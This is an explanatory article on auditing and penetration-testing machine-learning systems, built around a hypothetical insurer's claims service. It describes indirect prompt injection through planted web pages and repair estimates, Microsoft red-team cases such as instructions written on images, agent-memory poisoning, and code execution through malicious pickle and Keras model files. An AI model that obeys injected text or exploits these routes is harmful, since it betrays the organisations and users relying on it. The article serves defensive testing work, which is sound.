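# Security audits and penetration testing of machine-learning systems

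## What a security audit does, and what changes when software has learned its behaviour

A security audit systematically examines a system's security against stated criteria. Auditors read documents, interview staff, scan for known weaknesses and, with the owner's permission, attack the system to find out what an intruder could do. Auditors developed these methods for ordinary software, in which programmers write out the rules the machine follows.

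A machine-learning system is software that gets some of its behaviour from a model fitted to examples. Spam filters, face-recognition gates, chatbots and coding agents all work this way. They still run on servers and depend on passwords, databases and other people's code, so an audit of one includes everything in an audit of ordinary software. It also has to cover the model, the data it was trained on, the text it receives in use and the tools it can operate. An attacker can exploit any of these, sometimes without breaking into anything.

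### The conventional audit

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) lays out a sequence that testers of AI systems still start from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as Special Publication 800-115. It defines an "information security assessment", which is roughly the same thing as an audit, as finding out how well a system meets specific security objectives.

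In the planning phase, the assessors establish what is worth protecting, who might attack it and which safeguards are already in place, and they write an assessment plan. If the work includes attacks that the organisation's policies forbid, they also need rules of engagement, a document that authorises those attacks and sets their limits. In the execution phase, they look for vulnerabilities and, where it makes sense, confirm them. Afterwards, they trace the findings to root causes, recommend mitigations and write the report. Tracing root causes helps prevent the same problem from recurring. Somebody can patch a server in an afternoon, but if it was unpatched because nobody is responsible for patching, the next server will have the same vulnerability.

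Within that sequence auditors do several kinds of work, and it is easy to mistake the evidence from one for the evidence from another.

In a system review, reviewers read policies, architecture diagrams, configuration files, firewall rules and logs, at almost no risk to the running system. This gives them evidence of design and intention. A good password policy, for example, doesn't show whether the servers enforce it. Logs can also show what the system actually did. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of an intrusion sensor placed behind a firewall. If the sensor has recorded traffic that the firewall should have blocked, the firewall is misconfigured.

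A vulnerability assessment searches for known or likely weaknesses without proving that an attacker can exploit each one. Much of it is automatic. A scanner identifies the software on each machine and compares versions and responses with a database of known flaws. The resulting list of possible weaknesses includes many false positives. Scanners also rate each weakness in isolation, so three flaws that together would let an attacker in may each be rated minor. They can also overrate a weakness, for example by flagging a file server for sending passwords unencrypted when the server is public and uses no passwords.

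An audit of a machine-learning system needs a wider inventory than an audit of ordinary software. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) starts the assessment with an "AI bill of materials", which records the models and their versions, the sources of the training data, the software libraries and the interfaces. The assessor can then ask the usual security questions about these components, such as whether anyone would notice if a model file changed, whether a forgotten debugging page exposes the model's internals, and whether a stranger can open the page from which staff manage the model.

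A penetration test is an authorised attack, within agreed limits, that shows whether a weakness can be exploited and what harm follows. The testers gather information, attack, and use any access they gain to gather more, repeating the process until they reach the goal or run out of time. Most such tests look for combinations of flaws, which scanners miss. Harguess and Ward show how an assessment and a test fit together. Suppose the assessors note that a model's public interface sets no limit on the number of queries. The penetration tester sends a very large number of queries and tries to build a working copy of the model from the answers. If the copy works, the test has shown that the missing limit allows someone to steal the model.

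A successful attack shows that a system is vulnerable, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it is secure. Testers have a few weeks and avoid techniques that might crash a live service, while real attackers have neither constraint. Scarfone and colleagues also point out that testing is less likely than examination to find weaknesses in policy and configuration, which is one reason they advise organisations to combine the two.

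"Red teaming" has two meanings, so it helps to check which one an audit report uses. In conventional security, a red team plays a particular adversary with a particular goal. Senior management agrees to the exercise, but the staff who defend the system often don't know about it. The exercise yields one or a few complete attack paths and evidence of whether the defenders noticed. It is not meant for listing a system's flaws and does that poorly. In AI, the phrase covers adversarial testing of a system's behaviour more generally, including attempts to get a chatbot to produce offensive or dangerous text. This work overlaps with penetration testing when its purpose is security, but an "AI red team" may not have tested any servers.

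### Models, prompts and agents

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the model on a set of examples (the training data), measures how much its outputs differ from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The operator then runs the trained model on new inputs, which is called inference. A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam".

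A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers first train it on a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and then adjust it with smaller sets of good answers and human preferences. An application's developer usually begins the prompt with standing instructions (the system prompt), and the user's words follow.

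Many applications also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. In an agent, the surrounding software treats the model's output as a choice of action, such as running a search, editing a file or sending a message. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt, and lets the model choose the next step.

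In an ordinary program, an auditor can usually point to the line that grants or refuses access, but a machine-learning model has only weights, numbers that jointly produce its behaviour. The same input may also give different outputs on different runs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, notes that nobody currently has information-theoretic security proofs for the widely used algorithms. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, so auditors have to rely on testing more than they would in, say, cryptography.

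Language models pose an additional difficulty because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. The system prompt, the user's question and a retrieved web page all form one text, and nothing forces the model to treat the web page only as data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database and the database executes part of that text as a command.

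### The attack classes

Security engineers usually sort harm by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something, integrity means that nobody can alter data or behaviour without authority, and availability means that legitimate users get the service when they need it. The main attacks on learned systems fit these categories fairly well.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What suffers |
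|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Tampers with training data or with the model so that it learns behaviour the attacker wants, or stops working properly | Integrity, availability |
| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present | Mainly integrity |
| Direct prompt injection | Types text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions over the developer's | Any of the three |
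| Indirect prompt injection | Places such text in content that the model will read, such as a web page or an email | Any of the three |
| Model extraction | Copies a model's parameters or abilities by querying it | Confidentiality |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a given record was in the training data | Confidentiality |
| Data extraction | Recovers the contents of training records | Confidentiality |
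| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that make the model consume far more computation or time than usual | Availability |

Researchers in this field tend to write "privacy" where a conventional auditor would write "confidentiality". Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" both for leaks about the people in the training data and for theft of the model. An auditor should probably treat the two separately, since a leak may harm the people in the data, such as patients, while theft of the model may harm its owner's shareholders.

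For generative systems they add a fourth goal, misuse, which has no close counterpart in the older scheme. The attacker is typically the user, who wants to get past the owner's restrictions on the model's output. The attack succeeds when the system produces something its owner meant it to refuse, even though the service stays up and nobody's data leaks.

Prompt injection appears under every heading because it gives an attacker control of the model, and the damage depends on what the model can access. An attacker can use a chatbot with no tools or private data to embarrass its owner, and can use the same model to forward the owner's mail if it has access to a mailbox. An audit report that says "vulnerable to prompt injection" without describing the surrounding system omits most of what the owner needs to know.

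Attacks also differ in when they happen. An attacker who poisons the data usually does so before the model is deployed, and may never interact with the finished product. Evasion, extraction and prompt injection happen while the model is in use. A backdoor usually requires action at both stages, since someone must plant the behaviour during training and someone must later present the trigger.

### Failure without a break-in

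In an ordinary penetration test, the tester proves success by gaining access or control they should not have, such as a command line on someone else's server, a file that outsiders should not be able to read, or an account with new privileges. A learned system can fail without any such breach. A face-recognition gate has to accept faces, a chatbot has to accept questions, and a research assistant has to read web pages, so an attacker can cause the wrong behaviour by supplying a face, a question or a page through the interface the owner built for that purpose.

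In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026) say that whether an attacker has "penetrated" a system depends on what the system was for. They define penetration as feasibly inducing, under an explicit threat model, behaviour that is shaped by a learned model and violates an operational objective. An operational objective is an outcome that the system must preserve even under attack, such as keeping unauthorised people out of a building. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they know and what they can reach.

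A finding must meet every condition in the definition. There must be a path that the assumed attacker could really take. Altering the model's weights counts only if that attacker has gained access to where the weights are stored, which rules it out when the assumed attacker is a member of the public with a web browser. The tester must also observe the resulting behaviour, and that behaviour must defeat a stated objective.

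Their worked example is an assistant in a security operations centre, the office where an organisation's analysts watch for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up reports on known threats, recommends how severe each incident is and starts predefined response procedures. Its objective is that no serious incident is downgraded, closed or left unescalated without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The attacker is an outsider with no password to the centre's systems and no access to the model. The outsider does control some of the material the assistant will later read, because an intrusion leaves traces and the intruder chooses many of them, such as file names, email headers and the web pages behind suspicious links.

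The attacker sets up a page that looks like a routine software update and includes text telling automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms. The assistant retrieves the page while it examines the incident. If it treats the text as an instruction rather than as evidence, it rates a serious intrusion as harmless, and no analyst looks at it in time. The centre has then failed to do its job, even though the attacker has stolen no credentials and run no code on its machines.

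To turn this into a test, Allahbakhsh and colleagues first run the assistant on a known alert without the planted text, to confirm that it escalates correctly. Without this run, a wrong rating later might only show that the assistant is bad at rating alerts. They then introduce the text by a route open to the outsider and run an equivalent alert repeatedly, since the output varies. They write down beforehand what will count as failure: a rating below the escalation threshold, signs of compromise missing from the summary, or a recommendation to close the case. The record includes what the assistant retrieved, which tools it called and how the ticket ended up.

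That possibility is why they insist that not every model error is a penetration. Many errors involve no adversary and come from causes such as noisy inputs, too little training data, or conditions that have changed since training. A clumsy sentence in the assistant's summary is a defect, and so is a severity rating that an analyst dislikes. Either counts as a security finding only if an attacker can cause it and it breaks the stated escalation rule. They consider "the model was fooled" too vague to report.

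Auditors sort results by what an attacker can achieve. A penetration may be confirmed, or conditional on a certain configuration or set of permissions. A susceptibility ranks lower, because the attacker can influence the system's behaviour but has not yet defeated any security objective. Errors with no feasible attacker behind them go to the people responsible for the model's quality. A clean result means only that the tested scenarios produced no penetration under the stated assumptions.

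This helps keep trivial outputs out of a security report, but the assistant is hypothetical, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues give no success rates from a deployed system. The definition also depends heavily on the list of objectives. If the owner has written only that the assistant should be "trustworthy", a tester cannot show a violation, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues say that such objectives are too general to test.

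The definition also fits some attacks poorly. A thief who copies the customer database and leaves the model alone has induced no model behaviour, yet has clearly penetrated the system. Someone who copies a model through thousands of ordinary queries gets a correct answer to every one. Allahbakhsh and colleagues clearly mean to include conventional compromise, which they treat as a special case. It seems safest to read the definition as a second way for a test to succeed, alongside unauthorised access, and to list secrecy of the data and the model among the test's objectives.

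An attack's success may also be a matter of degree. Harguess and Ward observe that an attack on a model often worsens its performance without giving the attacker full control. If an altered input lowers a classifier's accuracy by ten points, the tester still has to work out whether that matters in that application. The loss could be negligible when sorting a photo album but intolerable when inspecting aircraft parts.

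### Three strategies of testing

No single kind of test will find all these failures in a learned system. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes an open guide called the AI Exchange. In that guide, *AI security testing* divides testing into three strategies.

Conventional security testing applies the penetration testing described above to the servers, accounts, interfaces and code around the model. It can detect an unprotected database or a management page without a login, but it cannot detect that a model follows instructions in the text of a web page, because the server operates normally when this happens.

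Model performance validation means running the model on inputs whose intended outputs are known and comparing the results with acceptance criteria. Developers already do this to check that the model works and to notice when its accuracy declines. It can also reveal security problems that cause a lasting change in behaviour, such as poisoned data or a tampered model. But a backdoor affects the model's output only when its trigger appears in the input, so a backdoored model can score perfectly on a test set that does not contain the trigger.

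AI security testing simulates attacks on the model itself. It can detect failures that occur only under attack, in a model that is intact and performs well on ordinary inputs. For predictive systems such as fraud detectors, OWASP ranks evasion, model theft and poisoning as the top concerns. For generative systems, the main concerns are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive data and careless handling of the output. Agents add further risks, such as unauthorised use of tools and false entries in the agent's stored memory. The steps resemble those of conventional security testing: set the scope, model the threats, design and run the attacks, rate the risks, repair, and test again.

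The strategies would reveal different things about the alert-rating assistant. A conventional test might find that outsiders can write to the ticket database directly. Validation would show that the assistant rates a standard collection of alerts correctly, and would still show this after the attacker's page went live. Only a test that plants hostile text where the assistant will read it can expose the downgraded alert.

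Testing the conventional software and the model separately can miss some flaws. When an application passes a model's answer straight to a web browser or a database, an attacker may be able to make the model write something that the browser or database then executes. The last step is a conventional injection flaw, with input produced by the model. A team that tests only the website may not think to attack through the model, while a team that tests only the model may see its output as harmless text. OWASP therefore advises testers of agents to combine the two kinds of testing and to include people with machine-learning skills and people with offensive-security skills on the same team.

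## Setting the scope: what to protect, which attacker, and how much access

Before testing starts, the system's owner and the testers agree on a scope: which parts of the system the testers may attack, which attackers they will imitate, what access they get and which results count as failures. Testers rarely find weaknesses in parts outside the scope, so a narrow scope can make a weak system look secure.

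### An insurer's claims service

A hypothetical insurer settles most small car-damage claims automatically. A policyholder opens a claim on the website, describes the accident, and uploads photographs and a garage's repair estimate. Three parts of the service depend on machine-learning models.

An insurer's classifier labels the damage in each photograph as none, minor, moderate or severe. To build it, the insurer downloaded a pretrained image model from a public repository and trained it further on photographs from old claims. The insurer retrains the classifier every three months on newly settled claims.

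A policy assistant answers questions from policyholders and staff. Its software searches a store of policy documents, individual contracts and internal claims manuals, and passes the relevant passages to a language model that an outside company hosts.

A payment agent uses the same hosted model. It reads the claim file, including the classifier's label and the text of the repair estimate, and queries the policy assistant about what the contract covers. It can approve payments of up to €500 and sends larger ones to a human claims handler. It also keeps notes on each policyholder and rereads them at the next claim.

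### From an inventory to a definition of failure

Scoping starts with an inventory. An AI bill of materials lists the models, data sources and libraries. For an agent, OWASP would have testers also list its tools and every route through which outside text reaches the model, including retrieved documents and tool results. *AI pentest scoping playbook*, a blog post by the practitioner Devansh, adds an owner, a version and a deployment environment for each component. The insurer would probably remember its models and databases, but could more easily forget the system prompts, the agent's notes, the software that extracts text from uploaded files, and the repository that supplied the original image model.

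Next the testers draw a data-flow diagram, which shows where each piece of data comes from and which components handle it. They mark the trust boundaries, the points where data from a less trusted source enters a component with more authority. For example, a garage writes the repair estimate, the policyholder uploads it, a parser extracts the text, and the agent reads that text in the same prompt as its own instructions. The estimate crosses one boundary at the upload, where ordinary software can reject a malformed file. It crosses another when its text enters the prompt, where the model may mistake a sentence in it for an instruction.

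The diagram should also show which component enforces the €500 limit. A manipulated agent cannot exceed the limit if the payment service refuses larger sums, but it can if the limit appears only in the agent's instructions.

The owner then writes down the operational objectives, which Allahbakhsh and colleagues allow to be either absolute rules or thresholds. An absolute rule for the insurer might be that the agent never approves more than €500 without a handler's consent. A threshold might be that altered photographs of undamaged cars fool the classifier at most once in a hundred tries.

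These objectives have to cover the losses the insurer fears. A fraudster who collects €490 for each of a hundred invented accidents never breaks the €500 rule, so the insurer also needs a rule that nothing a claimant or garage submits can make the agent pay a claim the policy does not cover.

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who work in or with Microsoft's AI red team, also recommend starting from the possible harm and working back to the paths that lead to it. They think this is more likely to produce findings tied to real risks than starting from a list of attacks. The harm depends heavily on the application. The same language model poses far more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write fiction.

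An attacker profile describes what one kind of attacker knows and can reach. Allahbakhsh and colleagues give as examples a member of the public, an insider, a supply-chain attacker who tampers with a dataset or plugin, and a physical attacker who changes the objects or lighting in front of a sensor. For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers by their capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model, its source code or the inputs it receives in use, or may only be able to send queries. It also matters whether an attacker who supplies training examples can choose their labels.

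If the insurer checks these capabilities for each person, it will find access that is easy to miss. A dishonest policyholder chooses the photographs given to the classifier, and also supplies training data, because the insurer retrains the classifier on settled claims. A claims handler decides the labels, so a corrupt handler controls that part of the training data. Whoever published the original image model could have altered it. A garage's estimates enter the agent's prompt in many claims, even if the garage never logs in to the service.

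Finally, before running any attack, the testers define an observable result for each objective. Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest grading failures by severity. An incorrect but harmless output ranks low, one that misleads a user but is reversible ranks in the middle, and an unauthorised action or material harm ranks high. At the insurer, a clumsy answer about opening hours would rank low and a payment on an uncovered claim would rank high. Fixing the criteria in advance prevents testers from later reporting a merely odd output as a finding, or the owner from dismissing a real one.

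### Drawing coverage from the public catalogues

Testers who work from memory mostly try attacks they already know. Three public catalogues help them cover more attacks, but each has a different purpose.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025) mainly provides a common vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They give each class an identifier, so two audit firms can tell whether they mean the same attack. The vocabulary is most useful when writing the threat model. The report leaves conventional attacks on servers and accounts to other taxonomies, and it does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept.

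ATLAS is a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It arranges attacks by tactic, a stage of an attack such as gaining access to the model, and by technique, a method of completing that stage. Testers use it to build realistic attack sequences. According to MITRE's release notes, *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. That version added several techniques relevant to the insurer's agent, including planting false entries in an agent's memory and sending data out through its tools.

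The same release introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. A team with three weeks could reasonably begin with the realized techniques, but it should also consider the others. The grade reflects published evidence, and organisations do not publish every incident, so a technique may be easy to use and effective well before it is graded "realized".

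ATLAS also changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that it has moved to monthly releases. They describe an industry project that finished a phase with the April 2026 updates and helped to develop, update and expand ATLAS with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. An audit report should therefore state which version of ATLAS the testers used.

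Testers can find test cases in the *AI Testing Guide*, which is separate from the AI Exchange. OWASP (2025) released version 1 on 26 November 2025 and divides the guide into four layers. The guide's public repository contains 32 test cases: 14 for the application layer, 7 for the model, 6 for the infrastructure and 5 for the data.

OWASP wrote the guide for testing trustworthiness in general, and about ten of the 32 cases have little to do with security, such as those on biased content, hallucinations and the diversity of the training data. A security audit can leave these out if its report makes that clear. Buyers should also be careful about ordering one layer at a time. A buyer who orders only "model testing" misses the test for model extraction, which is in the application layer, and the test for theft of a model during development, which is in the infrastructure layer.

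The insurer's repair estimate shows how the catalogues fit together. In NIST's vocabulary, hostile text in the estimate is indirect prompt injection, and a wrongful payment is an integrity violation. ATLAS lists what the attacker might do next, such as leaving a false note in the agent's memory so that the next claim also goes through. The *AI Testing Guide* has test cases for indirect prompt injection and for the limits on an agent's behaviour. The testers still have to write the scenario about garages and €500 payments themselves, since no general catalogue contains it.

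A team could also try one attack from each of the 32 test cases and learn very little. OWASP therefore tells testers of agents to set minimum coverage in advance by specifying which parts they will test (the model's reasoning, its use of tools, the infrastructure and the messages between agents), how deeply, and with how many attack inputs. They also test single messages and long conversations separately, because a model that resists an attack in one message may comply after ten.

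The insurer might require at least fifty different attacks on each route into the agent's prompt (claim descriptions, repair estimates, retrieved passages, tool results and stored notes). Fifty is arbitrary, but it gives the insurer something to check the finished work against. If the testers run out of time before they reach the stored notes, they report the notes as untested. OWASP counts such a gap as a finding.

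### How much access the testers need

The amount of access determines which methods testers can use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods by level of access. Some use gradients, which measure how a model's output would change if each part of its input or each weight changed slightly. With gradients, an attacker can adjust an input step by step towards one that the model gets wrong, instead of guessing which changes will work.

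| Access | What testers have | What they can do | What they cannot see or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, search by repeated queries, try attacks developed on another model | See why an attack worked or which component stopped it; search reliably for rare failures and hidden triggers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output | Use those probabilities to guide the search | Use whatever the owner withholds, often the gradients |
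| White-box | Weights, internal calculations and gradients | Run gradient-based attacks, study the model's internal workings, retrain it to bring out dormant abilities | Learn how the developers collected the data or what their own tests found |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Trace a fault to the data or to a design decision, choose better tests | Observe the model's behaviour, unless they can also query it |

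The terms in the table are not used consistently. Casper and colleagues count training data as outside-the-box access, while Vassilev and colleagues assume that a white-box attacker knows the training data. An audit report should therefore list what the testers received, since "white-box" access may or may not include the training data.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing has problems that more queries will not solve. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend on which inputs testers think are relevant. Testers may miss a backdoor, or an unusual phrasing that gets past the model's restrictions. They cannot test a model separately from the filter in front of it, so they may credit the model with resistance that comes from the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

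Owners have reasons to refuse wider access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) warns that overly broad access can make a company lose its competitive advantage or help bad actors exploit the system. It also argues that black-box evidence is valuable because the results show how the system would behave in practice. But it treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have.

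To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. The owner could let auditors run any calculation on the model through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. This "de facto white-box" access permits every attack in their comparison that full white-box access permits. Auditors could also work in a secure room, or under legal duties like those that bind auditors in other industries. These measures probably answer most of the confidentiality objection for a large developer, though somebody has to build and pay for the interface.

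A stronger objection is that white-box attacks can be unrealistic. Most people who attack a commercial service don't have its weights, so an attack that requires them may never happen. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical kind, and describe white-box analysis as a way to test a system against worst-case adversaries. Auditors therefore have good reason to avoid reporting a white-box result as if any customer could reproduce it.

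The fact that an attacker probably won't have the weights is not a strong reason to deny them to testers. Real attackers have more time than testers do, and extra access partly makes up for the difference. Testers can use the weights to find a weakness quickly, then try to exploit it through the public interface. The finding is realistic if that works, and otherwise they can report the weakness as conditional on a leak of the weights. A failed attack is also more reassuring when the testers had full access. The insurer owns its classifier and has little reason to withhold the weights from testers under contract.

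The insurer has no such choice for the hosted language model. Devansh points out that a company using another firm's model cannot audit the weights, test the training pipeline or verify the model's alignment. The insurer therefore cannot inspect the training data for poisoning. It can look for backdoors only by guessing at triggers, and it may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter that the provider could soon change. It can ask for the provider's own audit reports, but how much weight it gives them should depend on the access those auditors had.

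The customer still has much to test. *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), from the security assessment firm Schellman, assigns the security of the interface and the external network to the provider. The customer has to protect its access keys, handle the model's output safely and monitor usage. A company that hosts an open model itself must also check that its protections against unauthorised access work. One that has trained or fine-tuned a model should add the training data, possible leaks of that data and targeted attacks on the model to the scope. More than one of these cases applies to the insurer, because it trained the classifier and rents the language model.

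### Which attacks worked at Microsoft

Microsoft's experience partly supports the realism argument. By October 2024, its AI red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products in over 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks also take a lot of computation and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't allow.

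In one operation, testers attacked a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activity, but often complied when the testers wrote malicious instructions on an image. In another operation, testers attacked a whole application in several steps. They used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then used indirect prompt injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. They wrote all the injections by hand.

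Evidence from outside Microsoft supports this. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who examined 100 potentially adversarial webpages that had got past a machine-learning detector for phishing pages (fake pages used to steal passwords). The attackers had relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos.

These are reports of experience, though, not a controlled comparison of different methods on the same products. A team that gets in with a simple attack has little reason to try a complicated one, so the operations cannot show how many more weaknesses a gradient-based search would have found. Attackers who were caught using simple tricks may also differ from those who were not caught. The results justify trying simple attacks first and testing the whole application, but a tester who has the classifier's weights should still use them.

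The red team also skips attacks that a model isn't capable enough to fall for. A small model may not understand instructions written in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, so testing it with encoded attacks wastes time. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed users' instructions better, which Bullwinkel and colleagues think may also make them more susceptible to malicious instructions. If the insurer's provider switches to a more capable model, the testers may need to add back attacks they had ruled out.

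### Permission, money and isolation

The rules of engagement for an AI system need some clauses that an ordinary penetration test doesn't. Devansh wants written authorisation with names, signatures and dates, and a channel for disclosing critical findings immediately. The insurer can authorise attacks on its own software but not on the hosted model or a cloud company's servers, so the testers need the current terms of both providers and written consent for anything those terms forbid. The model's provider may mistake thousands of hostile prompts for abuse and suspend the account, so it is sensible to use a separate account for the tests to avoid interrupting real claims.

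For the assistant and the agent, the testers can invent policyholders with distinctive details. If one of those details appears in the wrong conversation, they will recognise the leak at once, and no real person will be harmed. The classifier is harder to test this way, because a realistic test needs real photographs, which may show faces and number plates. Devansh would forbid testers to extract user data, training data or weights except as authorised for a demonstration, and would require them to destroy all test data afterwards.

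The testers also need a spending limit. Providers commonly charge for a hosted model by the amount of text it processes, and an automated test may run hundreds of attacks many times each. Some attacks raise the bill further by making the model write very long outputs or trapping an agent in a loop. The insurer should set a cap on the test account and name someone who can stop the run.

An agent is harder to isolate than a chatbot. OWASP advises testing with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production. A faithful copy of the payment agent can therefore make real payments unless someone has replaced the payment service with a test ledger. The same applies to email and any other tool that affects the outside world.

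Someone must also verify that the isolation works. Suppose a developer tests how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and tells it that every machine it can reach is simulated. If a misconfiguration has left the test environment connected to the internet, the model may break into a real company's systems while doing what the testers asked.

Such a test would measure what a model can do rather than audit a product, but an audit of any agent with network access could go wrong in the same way. Telling the agent that it is in a test does not contain it. Before the first attack, the insurer's testers should try from inside the test environment to reach an outside website, send an email and make a payment, and confirm that all three attempts fail. They should repeat the check whenever someone changes the configuration. Because the language model runs on the provider's machines, the network must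 allow traffic to the provider's address, but it should block everything else.

### The insurer's scope table

The insurer can now put its decisions in one table. The last column lists what the plan leaves untested, which the testers will include in their report. They will add to the column anything they planned to test but didn't get to.

| Part | What must hold | Attackers imitated | Testers' access | What counts as failure | Untested |
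|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier | Altered photographs do not create false damage; weights and training photographs stay secret | Policyholder, corrupt handler, supplier of the original model | White-box, plus the insurer's code and training data | More than 1 in 100 altered photographs of undamaged cars labelled as damaged; a working copy of the model; any private training record exposed | The data behind the original image model |
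| Policy assistant | Policyholders can see only their own contracts and public documents | Policyholder, employee who can edit documents | Black-box for the hosted model; full access to the document store and search software | Any passage from another person's contract or an internal manual reaches a policyholder | The hosted model's weights, training and internal filters |
| Payment agent | No payment above €500 without a handler; no submitted text causes payment of an uncovered claim | Policyholder, garage | Black-box for the hosted model; full access to prompts, tools, notes and logs | Any approval on the test ledger that breaks either rule, in any run | The hosted model's internals; the bank's live payment system |
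| Website, servers and accounts | Outsiders cannot read claim files or change code and models | Outsider, employee with an ordinary account | Configuration files, architecture documents and test accounts | Unauthorised access to a claim file, an account or a stored model | The cloud company's own infrastructure |

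## Reviewing model files, components and serving software

The insurer's photo classifier began as a file downloaded from a public repository. Before the testers try to fool the classifier with altered photographs, they should find out what that file does when opened, who made it and what other software handles it. Much of this is ordinary code review, but model files in several common formats can contain a program, and developers often treat them only as data.

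### How loading a model can run code

To share a trained model, a developer saves it to disk, which turns the objects in memory into bytes. Loading the model rebuilds the objects. Python, the language of most machine-learning code, has a built-in format for this called pickle. The security company JFrog points out that PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, saves models with pickle by default.

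A pickle file stores a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the loader carries them out in order:

1. Some instructions put numbers, text or lists into a temporary working area.
2. Another kind looks up a function by name in the Python code installed on the computer.
3. An instruction called REDUCE runs that function on values from the working area and puts the result back there.
4. When the instructions end, the loader hands the finished object to the program that asked for it.

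A legitimate model file might name a function that turns stored bytes into an array of weights. But whoever writes the file can name almost any function, including one that runs an operating system command. The command runs during loading, before the model has received any input, and with the permissions of the user who loaded the file. The file can then rebuild a working model, so the victim may notice nothing. *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes a file that would send the victim's credentials to an attacker and still load the model correctly.

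Hugging Face, the company that runs the best-known public repository of models, developed a format called safetensors to remove this risk. A safetensors file has a header that lists each array's name, number type, dimensions and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for running a function. It also cannot hold the code that defines the model's structure, which must come from elsewhere. Some repositories supply that code alongside the weights, and a user who agrees to run it again faces the risk of running untrusted code.

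The security firm Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library in 2023. According to its *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), two consultants worked on the audit from 20 to 24 March, with access to the source code and documentation. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI were behind the audit and announced the result in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

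That audit covered one small library, not the services that convert old models to the new format. A converter generally has to load the pickle first, so it takes on the risk its users want to avoid. The security company HiddenLayer reported in *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024) that attackers could use Hugging Face's own conversion bot to reach other people's models. An auditor who finds a safetensors file should therefore ask who converted it and from what.

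### Loading modes meant to be safe

Many models are still stored as pickle files, so PyTorch has a restricted loading mode, set with `weights_only=True`, that accepts only the few functions needed to rebuild weights. Crighton and colleagues recommended this mode in 2023.

In 2025 Ji'an Zhou showed that a crafted file could run commands even in PyTorch's restricted mode. Zhou writes in the advisory, which appears in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, that PyTorch's documentation described the mode as safe, so people had chosen it to avoid this attack. (A CVE number is a public identifier for a security flaw.) INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixes it.

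A second flaw in the same mode became public in January 2026. The loader failed to check some of the file's instructions and its description of the stored data. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), an attacker could use this to corrupt memory and potentially run code. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists 2.10.0 as the first fixed version. A developer who switched to the restricted mode but upgraded only to 2.6.0 is still vulnerable to this second flaw.

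Keras, another library for building models, has had more trouble with its protective setting, `safe_mode=True`. A `.keras` file is an archive containing a configuration file that describes the model's layers. NVD's *CVE-2025-1550 Detail*, from the US government's database of flaws, describes how an attacker could edit this configuration to name Python functions and their arguments, which Keras would run during loading even with safe mode on. Keras 3.9 fixed this, according to Corgea's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading*.

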